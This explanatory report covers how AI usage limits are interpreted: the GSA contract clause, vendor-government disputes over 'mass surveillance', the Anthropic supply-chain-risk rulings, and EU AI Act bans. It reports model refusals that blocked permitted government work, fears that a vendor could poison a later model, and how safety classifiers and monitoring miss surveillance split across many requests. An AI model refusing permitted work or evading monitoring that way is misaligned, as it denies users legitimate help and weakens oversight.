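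The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. It applies when the government buys AI, but generally not when a contractor only uses AI internally. The clause no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments", but it lets the government test a model for bias, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and suspend the model's use at any time.

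The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley. A vendor's ban on surveillance may survive, because the clause overrides a usage policy only where the two conflict. A vendor can best protect such a limit by negotiating it into the scope of work. This will be harder for a small vendor that depends on its standard terms of service than for a large one whose model the agency badly wants.

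### The contracting officer decides first

Suppose a vendor's contract bans "surveillance of Americans", and the vendor learns that an agency is using its model to write the 100,000 profiles. The agency says that analysing data is not surveillance.

The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 sets the procedure for disputes over ordinary federal procurement contracts. The vendor submits a claim to the contracting officer, the government employee who manages the contract, and can ask for money or just for an interpretation of the disputed term. The officer generally has 60 days to decide or, for a larger claim, to say when a decision will come. A vendor that loses can appeal within 90 days to a board of contract appeals (usually the Armed Services Board for Pentagon contracts) or sue within a year in the Court of Federal Claims. Decisions from either can be appealed to the Federal Circuit.

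The board or court considers the contract afresh, without deferring to the contracting officer. But the standard disputes clause requires the contractor to keep performing and to comply with the officer's decision until the case is resolved. Contract cases often take more than a year. If the model wrote 1,000 profiles a day, it would finish all 100,000 in 100 days, probably before any judge had ruled.

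A vendor could switch the model off instead. A serious enough breach by the government can excuse the vendor from its remaining obligations, but if a judge later finds that there was no such breach, the vendor will have broken the contract. OpenAI has said that it could terminate its agreement if the department violated the terms. It could probably do so after a clear violation, but terminating over a disputed meaning of "deliberate" would be riskier. The passages OpenAI published do not include a procedure for resolving disputes.

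Winning may not help the vendor much either. These tribunals mainly award money, and it is hard to value the harm a vendor suffers when someone misuses its model to profile strangers. The residents are not parties to the contract, so they would normally have no claim under it. A ruling on the meaning of "surveillance" would still help the vendor in future dealings with the agency.

If a term is still ambiguous after a judge has considered the text and the circumstances, the judge may interpret it against whoever drafted it, a rule called *contra proferentem*. The rule would tend to hurt a vendor that wrote "mass surveillance" into its usage policy without defining it. It would help a vendor more when the government wrote the clause, unless the ambiguity was so obvious that the vendor should have asked about it before signing. Few AI companies could claim not to have noticed that "any lawful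 use" was vague after the public argument over it in 2026. The rule matters less for language both sides negotiated, as OpenAI and the department did in March.

Anthropic's position was even weaker because it supplied Claude Gov through partner companies, which agreed to the usage policy. A subcontractor usually cannot bring its own claim against the government under the 1978 Act. It needs the main contractor to sponsor the claim, and that company may not want a dispute with its biggest customer over another firm's definition of surveillance.

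The Pentagon also buys AI through "other transaction" agreements, which Congress created to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracting. Anthropic's two-year agreement, awarded in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million, was one of these. Most procurement rules do not apply to such agreements, and neither, generally, does the 1978 Act, so the parties write their own dispute procedure. A vendor with enough bargaining power could ask for an outside arbitrator or the right to suspend service during a dispute. A weaker vendor might accept a procedure that ends with a decision by a senior department official. It might still be able to sue for breach in the Court of Federal Claims, but it would be less certain how the case would proceed.

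### What Anthropic could not see

A vendor can avoid some of these disputes by building its definition into the product. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Separate safeguards watch for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Customers also accept a usage policy.

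Claude Gov has only some of this protection. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything or change what the model does, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also cannot read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is in place. The usage policy is therefore, in the court's words, "a purely contractual limit". If an analyst had used Claude Gov to write the profiles, Anthropic would have relied on a partner, a journalist or the department itself to find out.

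Claude's built-in limits interfered with the work of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because the agency was using the commercial version of the model. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside companies to fix the problem.

Training is the one layer that a vendor completes before it hands over the model, and the one the department said it feared. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance to reflect its own "moral and policy judgments". The court found no evidence that it would. But training does let a vendor influence later decisions about what counts as surveillance, even though it can't see them being made. The department already tests each model before using it, and can reject one that refuses too much.

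OpenAI says its arrangement provides more control. Its models run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that OpenAI operates, and engineers with security clearances help the government use them. The company says it can independently check that nobody crosses its red lines by running and updating classifiers, programs that sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable.

The company also argues that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon. A drone does need an onboard model if it must keep choosing targets after jamming cuts its radio link. However, Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. The restriction also would not prevent a model in a data centre from ranking targets.

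Forbidden surveillance is difficult for the classifier to identify. Suppose one request in 10,000 involves it, and the classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would flag 90 correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. Someone would have to sort these, often without knowing why the analyst asked. A request to match anonymous phones to home addresses may look the same whether the phones belong to a foreign militia or to residents of an American city.

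The published terms do not specify who prevails if the safety stack blocks a request that the department considers lawful. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the stack, but it also agreed to "all lawful purposes". Astral Codex Ten concluded that OpenAI's methods could enforce its red lines only if the company may block some lawful uses, and asked OpenAI to publish the part of the agreement that allows this.

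### The model interprets too

A classifier or language model instructed "do not assist mass surveillance" has to determine what that covers. It does so in seconds, often with no lawyer involved, and the result controls whether the work goes ahead.

Different models do not always agree on how a rule applies. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, Luxi He and colleagues (2025) studied how a panel of language models applied written rules of behaviour to 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They treated the models as a group of reasonable interpreters. If the panel splits evenly on whether a response obeys a rule, the rule's wording has not settled the case.

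They then tested two remedies modelled on legal practice. The first was to rewrite rules that caused disagreement, as an agency might revise a vague regulation. The second was to keep the rules unchanged and add instructions on how to interpret them, similar to the canons that guide judges. Both made the panel's judgments significantly more consistent.

These remedies could help a vendor that wants its model to apply a usage policy predictably, but consistent interpretations can still be inaccurate. Models that learned from similar text could all adopt a meaning of "surveillance" that a judge would reject. Whoever writes the interpretive instructions also gains a good deal of power. An instruction to follow the technical meaning in FISA would let a model write the 100,000 profiles, while an instruction to consider the harm the rule was meant to prevent would probably stop it. He and colleagues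 observe that legal systems restrain interpreters through safeguards such as appeals, and that AI training has nothing comparable.

AI companies have nonetheless been giving their models more room for judgment. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train Claude's character, keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters and otherwise mostly explains the reasons behind its guidance. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, given the company's explanations and broader intentions. The constitution also says Claude's support for checks and balances should not depend on whether the law requires them.

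A model trained this way might refuse a lawful request to profile a city, the kind of refusal GSA tried to forbid in its March draft. But the constitution may not determine what Claude Gov does, because Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version gives them five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and ordinarily treats instructions as the clearest sign of what people want. The analyst's instructions in the profiling example are clear, so a reason to refuse would have to come from OpenAI's fixed boundaries or from another value, such as minimizing harm. The model might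 have to decide how much weight to give that reason.

Even a model with good judgment may lack the facts it needs. An agency could ask for the 100,000 profiles in 100,000 separate conversations, and each might look like an ordinary background check. No single request would be "mass" surveillance. A vendor that could see all the requests together might notice the pattern, but Anthropic could not see any of the requests sent to Claude Gov.

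A model's interpretation can also change when the vendor replaces the model. In his January memorandum, Hegseth asked for the latest models within 30 days of their public release. A new model might refuse a request that the old one accepted, or the reverse, even though the contract hasn't changed. GSA's clause requires vendors to report any material weakening of a model's guardrails to the government within seven days, but the government may welcome the change.

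## What did the courts decide in the Anthropic cases?

Anthropic challenged the Department of War in two courts in 2026 and got opposite results. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk twice on the same day, under two different laws. On August 27 a trial judge in California threw out one designation, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other. Both courts had to interpret the phrase "supply chain risk". Neither ruling depended on what "mass surveillance" or "autonomous weapon" means, although the dispute began over limits on those uses.

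### From contract talks to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, some of Amodei's reasons for keeping the bans were technical. Anthropic thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended and was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

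The two sides also disagreed about who would apply the limits in practice. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Still, Michael had reason to worry, because an officer who has to call a vendor during an operation depends on the vendor's reading of the contract.

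Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

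The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designations on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

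### One phrase, two definitions

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a globalized computer industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, belongs to the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a similar power to the heads of other agencies too. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls it rarely used. The two definitions of "supply chain risk" share most of their wording but differ on the points that mattered to Anthropic.

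| | 2010 law (§ 3252) | 2018 law (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What it is done to | A national security system | Covered information technology products |
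| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or the data on it |
| Warning to the supplier | The law does not require it | Required beforehand, unless national security is urgent |
| Which court hears a challenge | An ordinary trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Under either law, the official must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

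### Judge Lin reads "adversary"

The California case went to Judge Rita Lin, who had earlier let the *Ambriz* wiretap suit against Google proceed. She suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August.

The department based its designation on a four-page memorandum by Michael. He reasoned that Anthropic's terms restricted the military "beyond the limitations imposed by law" and so amounted to "an operational veto". A veto, he argued, met the 2010 definition. Lin held that the definition is aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The Senate committee behind the law had written about counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Courts give extra weight to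 an agency's early reading of a law, and this one supported Anthropic.

The government argued that Anthropic might turn to sabotage because the company had failed to get its way. Lin found nothing linking Anthropic's open refusal to a risk of secret sabotage. The department's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Anthropic differed only in having lost the department's trust. If distrust were enough, she reasoned, the Secretary could label any vendor he found arrogant, and the limits Congress wrote would not constrain him.

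Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, who works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supported the government in the other case. His argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but the 2010 law is about adversaries, and an unsuitable supplier isn't necessarily an adversary.

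Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of any. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude. The government replied that this would not keep Claude out of its subcontractors' work, and Lin answered that ordinary rules already limit subcontracts with firms the government has barred. That answer is weaker than the rest of her opinion, because the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include Claude. Her stronger point was that Michael had not raised the subcontractor problem in his memorandum.

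The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, then asked Lin to assume that he could not have meant what he wrote. She read his words literally, as contractors had. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

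### The D.C. Circuit reads "any person"

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He began from the fact that Anthropic, through training, "encodes restrictions into Claude" that keep the model from doing certain tasks. He reasoned roughly that Anthropic is a "person" that manipulates the product's design by training Claude to refuse some requests, and that a refusal denies the user a function. He concluded that the risk of this happening in a military system is a supply chain risk.

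Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes much of the opinion. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the 2010 law, because he thought its definition was narrower.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs before it, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think Congress meant the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

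Both readings have support in the text. The majority can point out that the 2018 law uses "any person" and "manipulate" where the 2010 law uses "an adversary" and "subvert", and Congress presumably changed the words for a reason. "Extract data", which is also new, does not sound malicious either. But if "manipulate" covers any change to how a product works, the rest of the list is almost entirely redundant, since a saboteur also manipulates the product, and Congress had no need to write "maliciously". The word "otherwise" also suggests that the earlier verbs are examples of the kind of manipulation Congress had in mind. Henderson's reading fits the list better, but she has a harder time explaining why Congress dropped "subvert".

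Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements point to a narrower set of threats. The dictionary reading does produce odd results. If the Army bought delivery drones whose software keeps them out of public parks, the company that sold them could be a supply chain risk on the majority's reading, because it designed the product to deny a function, even though it did so openly and for everyone's safety. An official would still have to find that excluding the drones was necessary for national security, but the definition would no longer protect the company.

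The reasoning seems to apply to Anthropic's competitors too. OpenAI's "safety stack" also denies a function whenever it blocks a request, so the company's red lines may last only as long as the department tolerates them. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes the ruling for leaving contractors unsure what could count as a risk.

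### Could Anthropic change a model already in use?

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence before Lin showed that it could not, because the company has no access to a model once it is in place. Anthropic must train a replacement to change anything.

The government's account shifted as this became clear. On March 17, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk of updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that they feared Anthropic would poison a future version of Claude. Lin treated this shift as one sign that the official reasons were a pretext.

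Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it has no back door or remote kill switch. As Bot Mutiny reports, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a fair point, because the department wants new models within 30 days of their release. Having an installed copy of Claude that nobody can tamper with is only limited reassurance if that copy will be out of date in months.

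Lin replied that the department chooses when to install a new model and can examine it first. But evaluators might run 10,000 realistic prompts without a refusal and still miss a situation nobody thought to include. At the May hearing, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They were right about the technology, but every other vendor's model is a black box too, so unpredictability alone can't explain why the department excluded only Anthropic.

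The majority therefore also needed evidence about Anthropic in particular. It cited Claude's restrictions, which had blocked tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", and a dispute about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had asked Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's part in the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working.

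Lin had considered much the same evidence and given it little weight. The refusals she knew of were at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the commercial version of Claude. One unnamed executive had commented on the operation to a contractor, but the record did not show whether the concern was moral, legal or technical. Anthropic took no steps to stop the use of Claude in the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

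### How much the courts deferred

Lin wrote that the designation could not stand even under "maximum deference." The court might have deferred considerably to a prediction that Anthropic would commit covert sabotage, but the department had to offer some articulable basis for it.

The D.C. Circuit's broad definition left the department with much less to predict. The department had to show only a risk that Claude would refuse a military request, and Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some requests. The majority found "ample support" for such a risk, and under so broad a definition it hardly needed to defer to the department on the facts.

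The courts' difference in deference is easier to see in how they treated less intrusive measures, because the two laws use the same words on that point. Lin wanted evidence that the department had considered such measures. The majority accepted that Hegseth preferred "a clean break" to the delay and expense of examining how each contractor used Claude. That explains why a narrower measure would be inconvenient, but it doesn't show that none was reasonably available.

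In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. All three judges, including Henderson, thought the balance favoured the government. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, quotes the order, against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. But at the hearing in May, Henderson said, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

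### Punishment for speech, or a failed negotiation?

Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety, but they disagreed about whether the government had acted because of that advocacy.

Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions anyway. Anthropic could easily show the first part because Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk increased when the company began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin added that the department had accepted the usage restrictions for about two years, had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and had never mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

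Lin also relied on what officials did afterwards. The day after Michael helped label the company a threat, he thought a contract was close. In April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Lin could not reconcile this conduct with a sincere fear of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting AI regulation. The best evidence for this is that on February 24, two days before Amodei published his refusal, Hegseth told Anthropic it could avoid the designation by accepting the term. Lin thought signing would not have helped, because the government's lawyers said they feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract provided. That inference seems strained, since the lawyers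 made this argument in court months later.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to because the courts reviewed different government actions. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under the 2018 law. Lin also considered the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from every military contractor. The department would probably have dropped Anthropic over the contract term even if Amodei had never given an interview. It seems less likely that the President would have stopped the housing finance agency from using Claude if Anthropic had refused quietly.

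The courts also split over whether Anthropic should have had a warning. Lin held that it should have, because there was no emergency and the company could have corrected Michael's mistake about deployed models. She drew on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier that faulted the Pentagon for labelling Hesai, a sensor maker, a "Chinese military company" without first letting it respond. The *Anthropic* majority held that the need to move quickly justified giving notice afterwards. It added that any error under the 2018 law was harmless, because the department sent its supporting documents on March 19, considered Anthropic's reply and rejected it on June 3. But Hegseth had already announced that the decision was "final", so he may not have considered the reply with an open mind.

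### What the government may still do

Both rulings are in force, and they mostly govern different actions. The table shows how they fit together, assuming that neither changes on appeal.

| Government action | Allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Require an any-lawful-use clause, and buy from vendors that accept it | Yes | Neither court held otherwise |
| Keep Claude out of the Department of War's systems | Yes | The D.C. Circuit upheld the 2018-law designation |
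| Forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for the department | Yes | The same designation covers this |
| Forbid contractors to do any business with Anthropic | No | Lin struck this down, and the government conceded it had no authority |
| Make civilian agencies drop Claude under the President's February order | No | Lin found the order retaliatory |
| End one agency's contract for ordinary, lawful reasons | Yes | Lin expressly left agencies this freedom |

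Losing in California therefore made little difference to the department itself, because the surviving designation lets it do nearly everything the 2010 law would have allowed. Lin's ruling matters more to Anthropic's other business. The company had estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by at least half, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

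Civilian agencies could still try to use the 2018 law, which gives its power to agency heads in general. The Treasury, for example, could make its own finding that Claude is a supply chain risk. It would have to give its own reasons, and Anthropic could again argue that the motive was retaliation, but only in the D.C. Circuit.

### The terms nobody defined

Lin did not define "mass surveillance" or "lethal autonomous warfare". She was deciding whether a company that openly insists on such limits is an adversary, and the answer would be the same if the limits concerned something else. The D.C. Circuit's holdings do not depend on a definition either, so Katsas's imprecise description of the ban did not affect them. He opens his opinion by describing a ban on "domestic surveillance", without the word "mass". Read literally, that would include tapping one suspect's phone with a warrant, which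 Anthropic's ban does not prohibit.

The opinion comes closest to describing an autonomous weapon when it says that, in war, Claude might identify an object as a military target, determine that the criteria for attack "are satisfied" and launch a strike. This resembles the Pentagon's own definition, but it is only an example of the technology's power. It doesn't help determine whether a drone that hunts for a scattered formation, or a model that ranks targets for an officer's approval, counts as an autonomous weapon. Both supply chain laws contain the word "surveil", but there it means a supplier spying on the government's systems, which nobody accused Anthropic of doing.

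So neither ruling would help decide whether writing the 100,000 profiles in the earlier example was surveillance. If a vendor has accepted an any-lawful-use clause, the department's lawyers will be the first to answer that question and may be the only ones who do.

Anthropic would have lost in the D.C. Circuit even with a precise definition, because the majority objected to a vendor building its own limits into a product, and even a narrow limit denies a function. But vagueness probably hurt the company somewhat. The majority upheld the designation partly because the department had been left "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended" after the dispute over the operation abroad. If the contract had stated plainly which operations it covered, the two sides would have had less to argue about, and the government would have had one fewer incident to cite.

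### Rehearing and appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court ("en banc"). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that American firms could now be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

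The majority's ruling conflicts with Lin's on speech and notice. The conflict is weaker on the meaning of "supply chain risk" because, as the majority noted, the two courts were interpreting different wording.

The full court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts it will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show the full court is willing to step in, but how strongly they support the prediction depends on how often it has declined to do so. If it declines here, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

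The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, without asking for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled, which it now has. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August decision. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment, but the period may have begun after August 27, because Lin left the exact terms of the relief to a separate order. If the Ninth Circuit takes up her decision, it will be free to disagree with the D.C. Circuit about whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech. A split between the two appeals courts would give the Supreme Court a stronger reason to hear the dispute.

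## Who interprets the European Union's list of banned AI practices?

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over a contract partly because Congress has passed no general list of forbidden uses of AI. The European Union has one, in Article 5 of its AI Act. The bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what they mean, but it does not seem to have ruled on any of them yet. For now, companies, national regulators and the European Commission (the EU's executive) interpret them.

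The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe the eight original bans. In short, they forbid AI systems that:

- manipulate or deceive people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploit people's age, disability or poverty with similar results
- score people on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
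- predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- use people's faces or other biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- identify people remotely in public places in real time for law enforcement, with some exceptions

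The Commission's 2021 proposal had a shorter list that did not include emotion recognition, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). Slides from the Council of the European Union described the proposed bans as "deliberately narrow". The final bans are also narrow, because each applies only if several conditions are all met, so a product that doesn't meet one of them falls outside that ban.

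### Live facial recognition

The last ban on the list has five conditions. It applies only when someone *uses* a system for *remote* biometric identification, in *real time*, in a *publicly accessible space*, for *law enforcement*.

The ban applies only to "use," so a company may still sell live facial recognition to the police, and a city may install cameras capable of it. A system is "remote" if it identifies people without their active involvement. A camera that checks power plant workers' faces as they step up to the gate is not remote, but a street system is, even if signs warn pedestrians about the cameras.

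The Act treats identification as real-time if the system captures, compares and matches faces without significant delay. Short delays still count as real time, so the police cannot avoid the ban by adding a pause. But the Act doesn't set a limit in minutes, and the police may search recorded footage later. In one of the Commission's examples, the police identify the organizer of an unannounced protest by comparing street recordings with photographs from social media. Article 5 allows this, but the Commission doubts that other European law would, since the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in a similar case.

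One reason to treat live searches more strictly is that officers have only minutes to check each match. If a system scans 50,000 football fans and wrongly matches one in a thousand, it flags 50 innocent people. But someone deciding whether to attend a protest may care little whether the police identify them that afternoon or the next morning, and cheaper computing makes later searches easier to run on everyone.

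The exceptions cover searches for missing people and certain victims, specific threats to life or of terrorism, and suspects in listed serious crimes. They apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing such use, and the police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. They do not cover scanning a stadium crowd against a general watchlist or looking for an ordinary burglar. Ireland and Denmark can opt out of this ban under special arrangements.

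### Emotions at work

Article 5 forbids AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in the workplace. It doesn't specify a method, but the Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, gait or typing rhythm. The ban therefore covers software that detects anger from how an employee hits the keys, but not from the words they type.

Elsewhere the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data, and the Commission thinks the ban should have a similar scope for consistency. A judge could object that the drafters could have used this defined term in the ban but did not.

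The narrower reading leaves an obvious loophole. Suppose a vendor sells call centres a tool that analyses employees' voices for irritation. The vendor could redesign it to transcribe each call, delete the audio and use a language model to infer the employee's mood from the transcript. This would probably be legal under the Commission's reading, though the employer would learn much the same thing. One reason for the ban in the Act is doubt about the science of emotion recognition, partly because expressions vary between cultures. That reason may apply less to words than to faces. But the other reason is the employer's power over workers, which is a concern whichever method the tool uses.

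Elsewhere the guidelines widen the ban. They apply "workplace" to job candidates because the imbalance of power already exists during hiring. They also block some attempts to avoid the ban by relabelling, such as a vendor claiming that its system detects an angry "attitude" instead of anger. Then they narrow the ban again with an exception that Article 5 does not contain, allowing emotion recognition for staff training if the results are not shared with the personnel department and cannot affect anyone's career.

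| Use | Does Article 5 ban it, according to the Commission? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Police scan a crowd live against a general watchlist | Yes | No exception fits |
| Police search recorded footage for a protester | No | Not in real time |
| A shopping mall looks for shoplifters live, for itself | No | Not law enforcement |
| The mall does the same on behalf of the police | Yes | Law enforcement |
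| A call centre tracks anger in its employees' voices | Yes | Workplace, biometric data |
| It tracks anger in its customers' voices | No | Customers are not at work |
| A camera counts how often a newsreader smiles | No | A smile is not an emotion |
| A device watches office workers for signs of burnout | Yes | Not a medical or safety reason |

A use marked "no" in the table may still be illegal under other rules. The Dutch data protection authority stopped a supermarket from using live facial recognition against shoplifters, and a French court rejected facial recognition at the entrances of two schools. Both decisions relied on data protection law. The AI Act also has a second tier of rules for "high-risk" systems, which include most emotion recognition and remote identification that Article 5 allows. The EU has postponed those rules for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

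### From the company to Luxembourg

The company that builds or uses a system interprets the bans first. When the bans took effect in February 2025, companies had to do this without the Commission's guidelines, which came out two days later. In the guidelines, the Commission expects vendors to build in reasonable safeguards and forbid illegal uses in their terms. But an employer that uses AI to read its workers' emotions breaks the law even if the contract allows it. In the American disputes, by contrast, the restriction existed only if the vendor could get it into the contract. European vendors may be no better able than American ones to see what customers do, and the Commission does not want them to monitor customers generally.

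National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that police product safety, interpret the bans next. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint, and the complainant need not be a victim. This avoids much of the standing problem that defeated American challenges to secret surveillance. If a case crosses borders, the authority must inform the Commission and the other countries, and the Commission may decide whether the practice is illegal. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

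The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment, expanded the role of the Commission's AI Office. The Office now has sole authority over most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI built into very large platforms and search engines. It has authority over a company using such a system only if the company belongs to the same group as the provider. So if an employer used a chatbot to read its workers' emotions, the AI Office would deal with the chatbot's maker and a national authority would deal with the employer. The two authorities could initially interpret the same ban differently.

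The Commission's guidelines are meant to prevent such differences in interpretation, but they are not binding. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also tells companies that each case needs its own assessment. The Commission argues that authorities should read the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines and interfere most with others' freedom. It does not always follow its own advice, for example when it interprets how the bans apply to job candidates.

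People affected by a banned practice can also ask a national court directly for an injunction. The judge may reject the Commission's reading of the Act, much as an American judge can reject an agency's reading of a law after *Loper Bright*. A judge who is unsure can ask the Court of Justice what the Act means, and a country's highest courts generally must ask if the answer is unclear and matters to the case. The Court's answer binds courts and regulators throughout the EU. Companies can also challenge the AI Office's decisions in the Court, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

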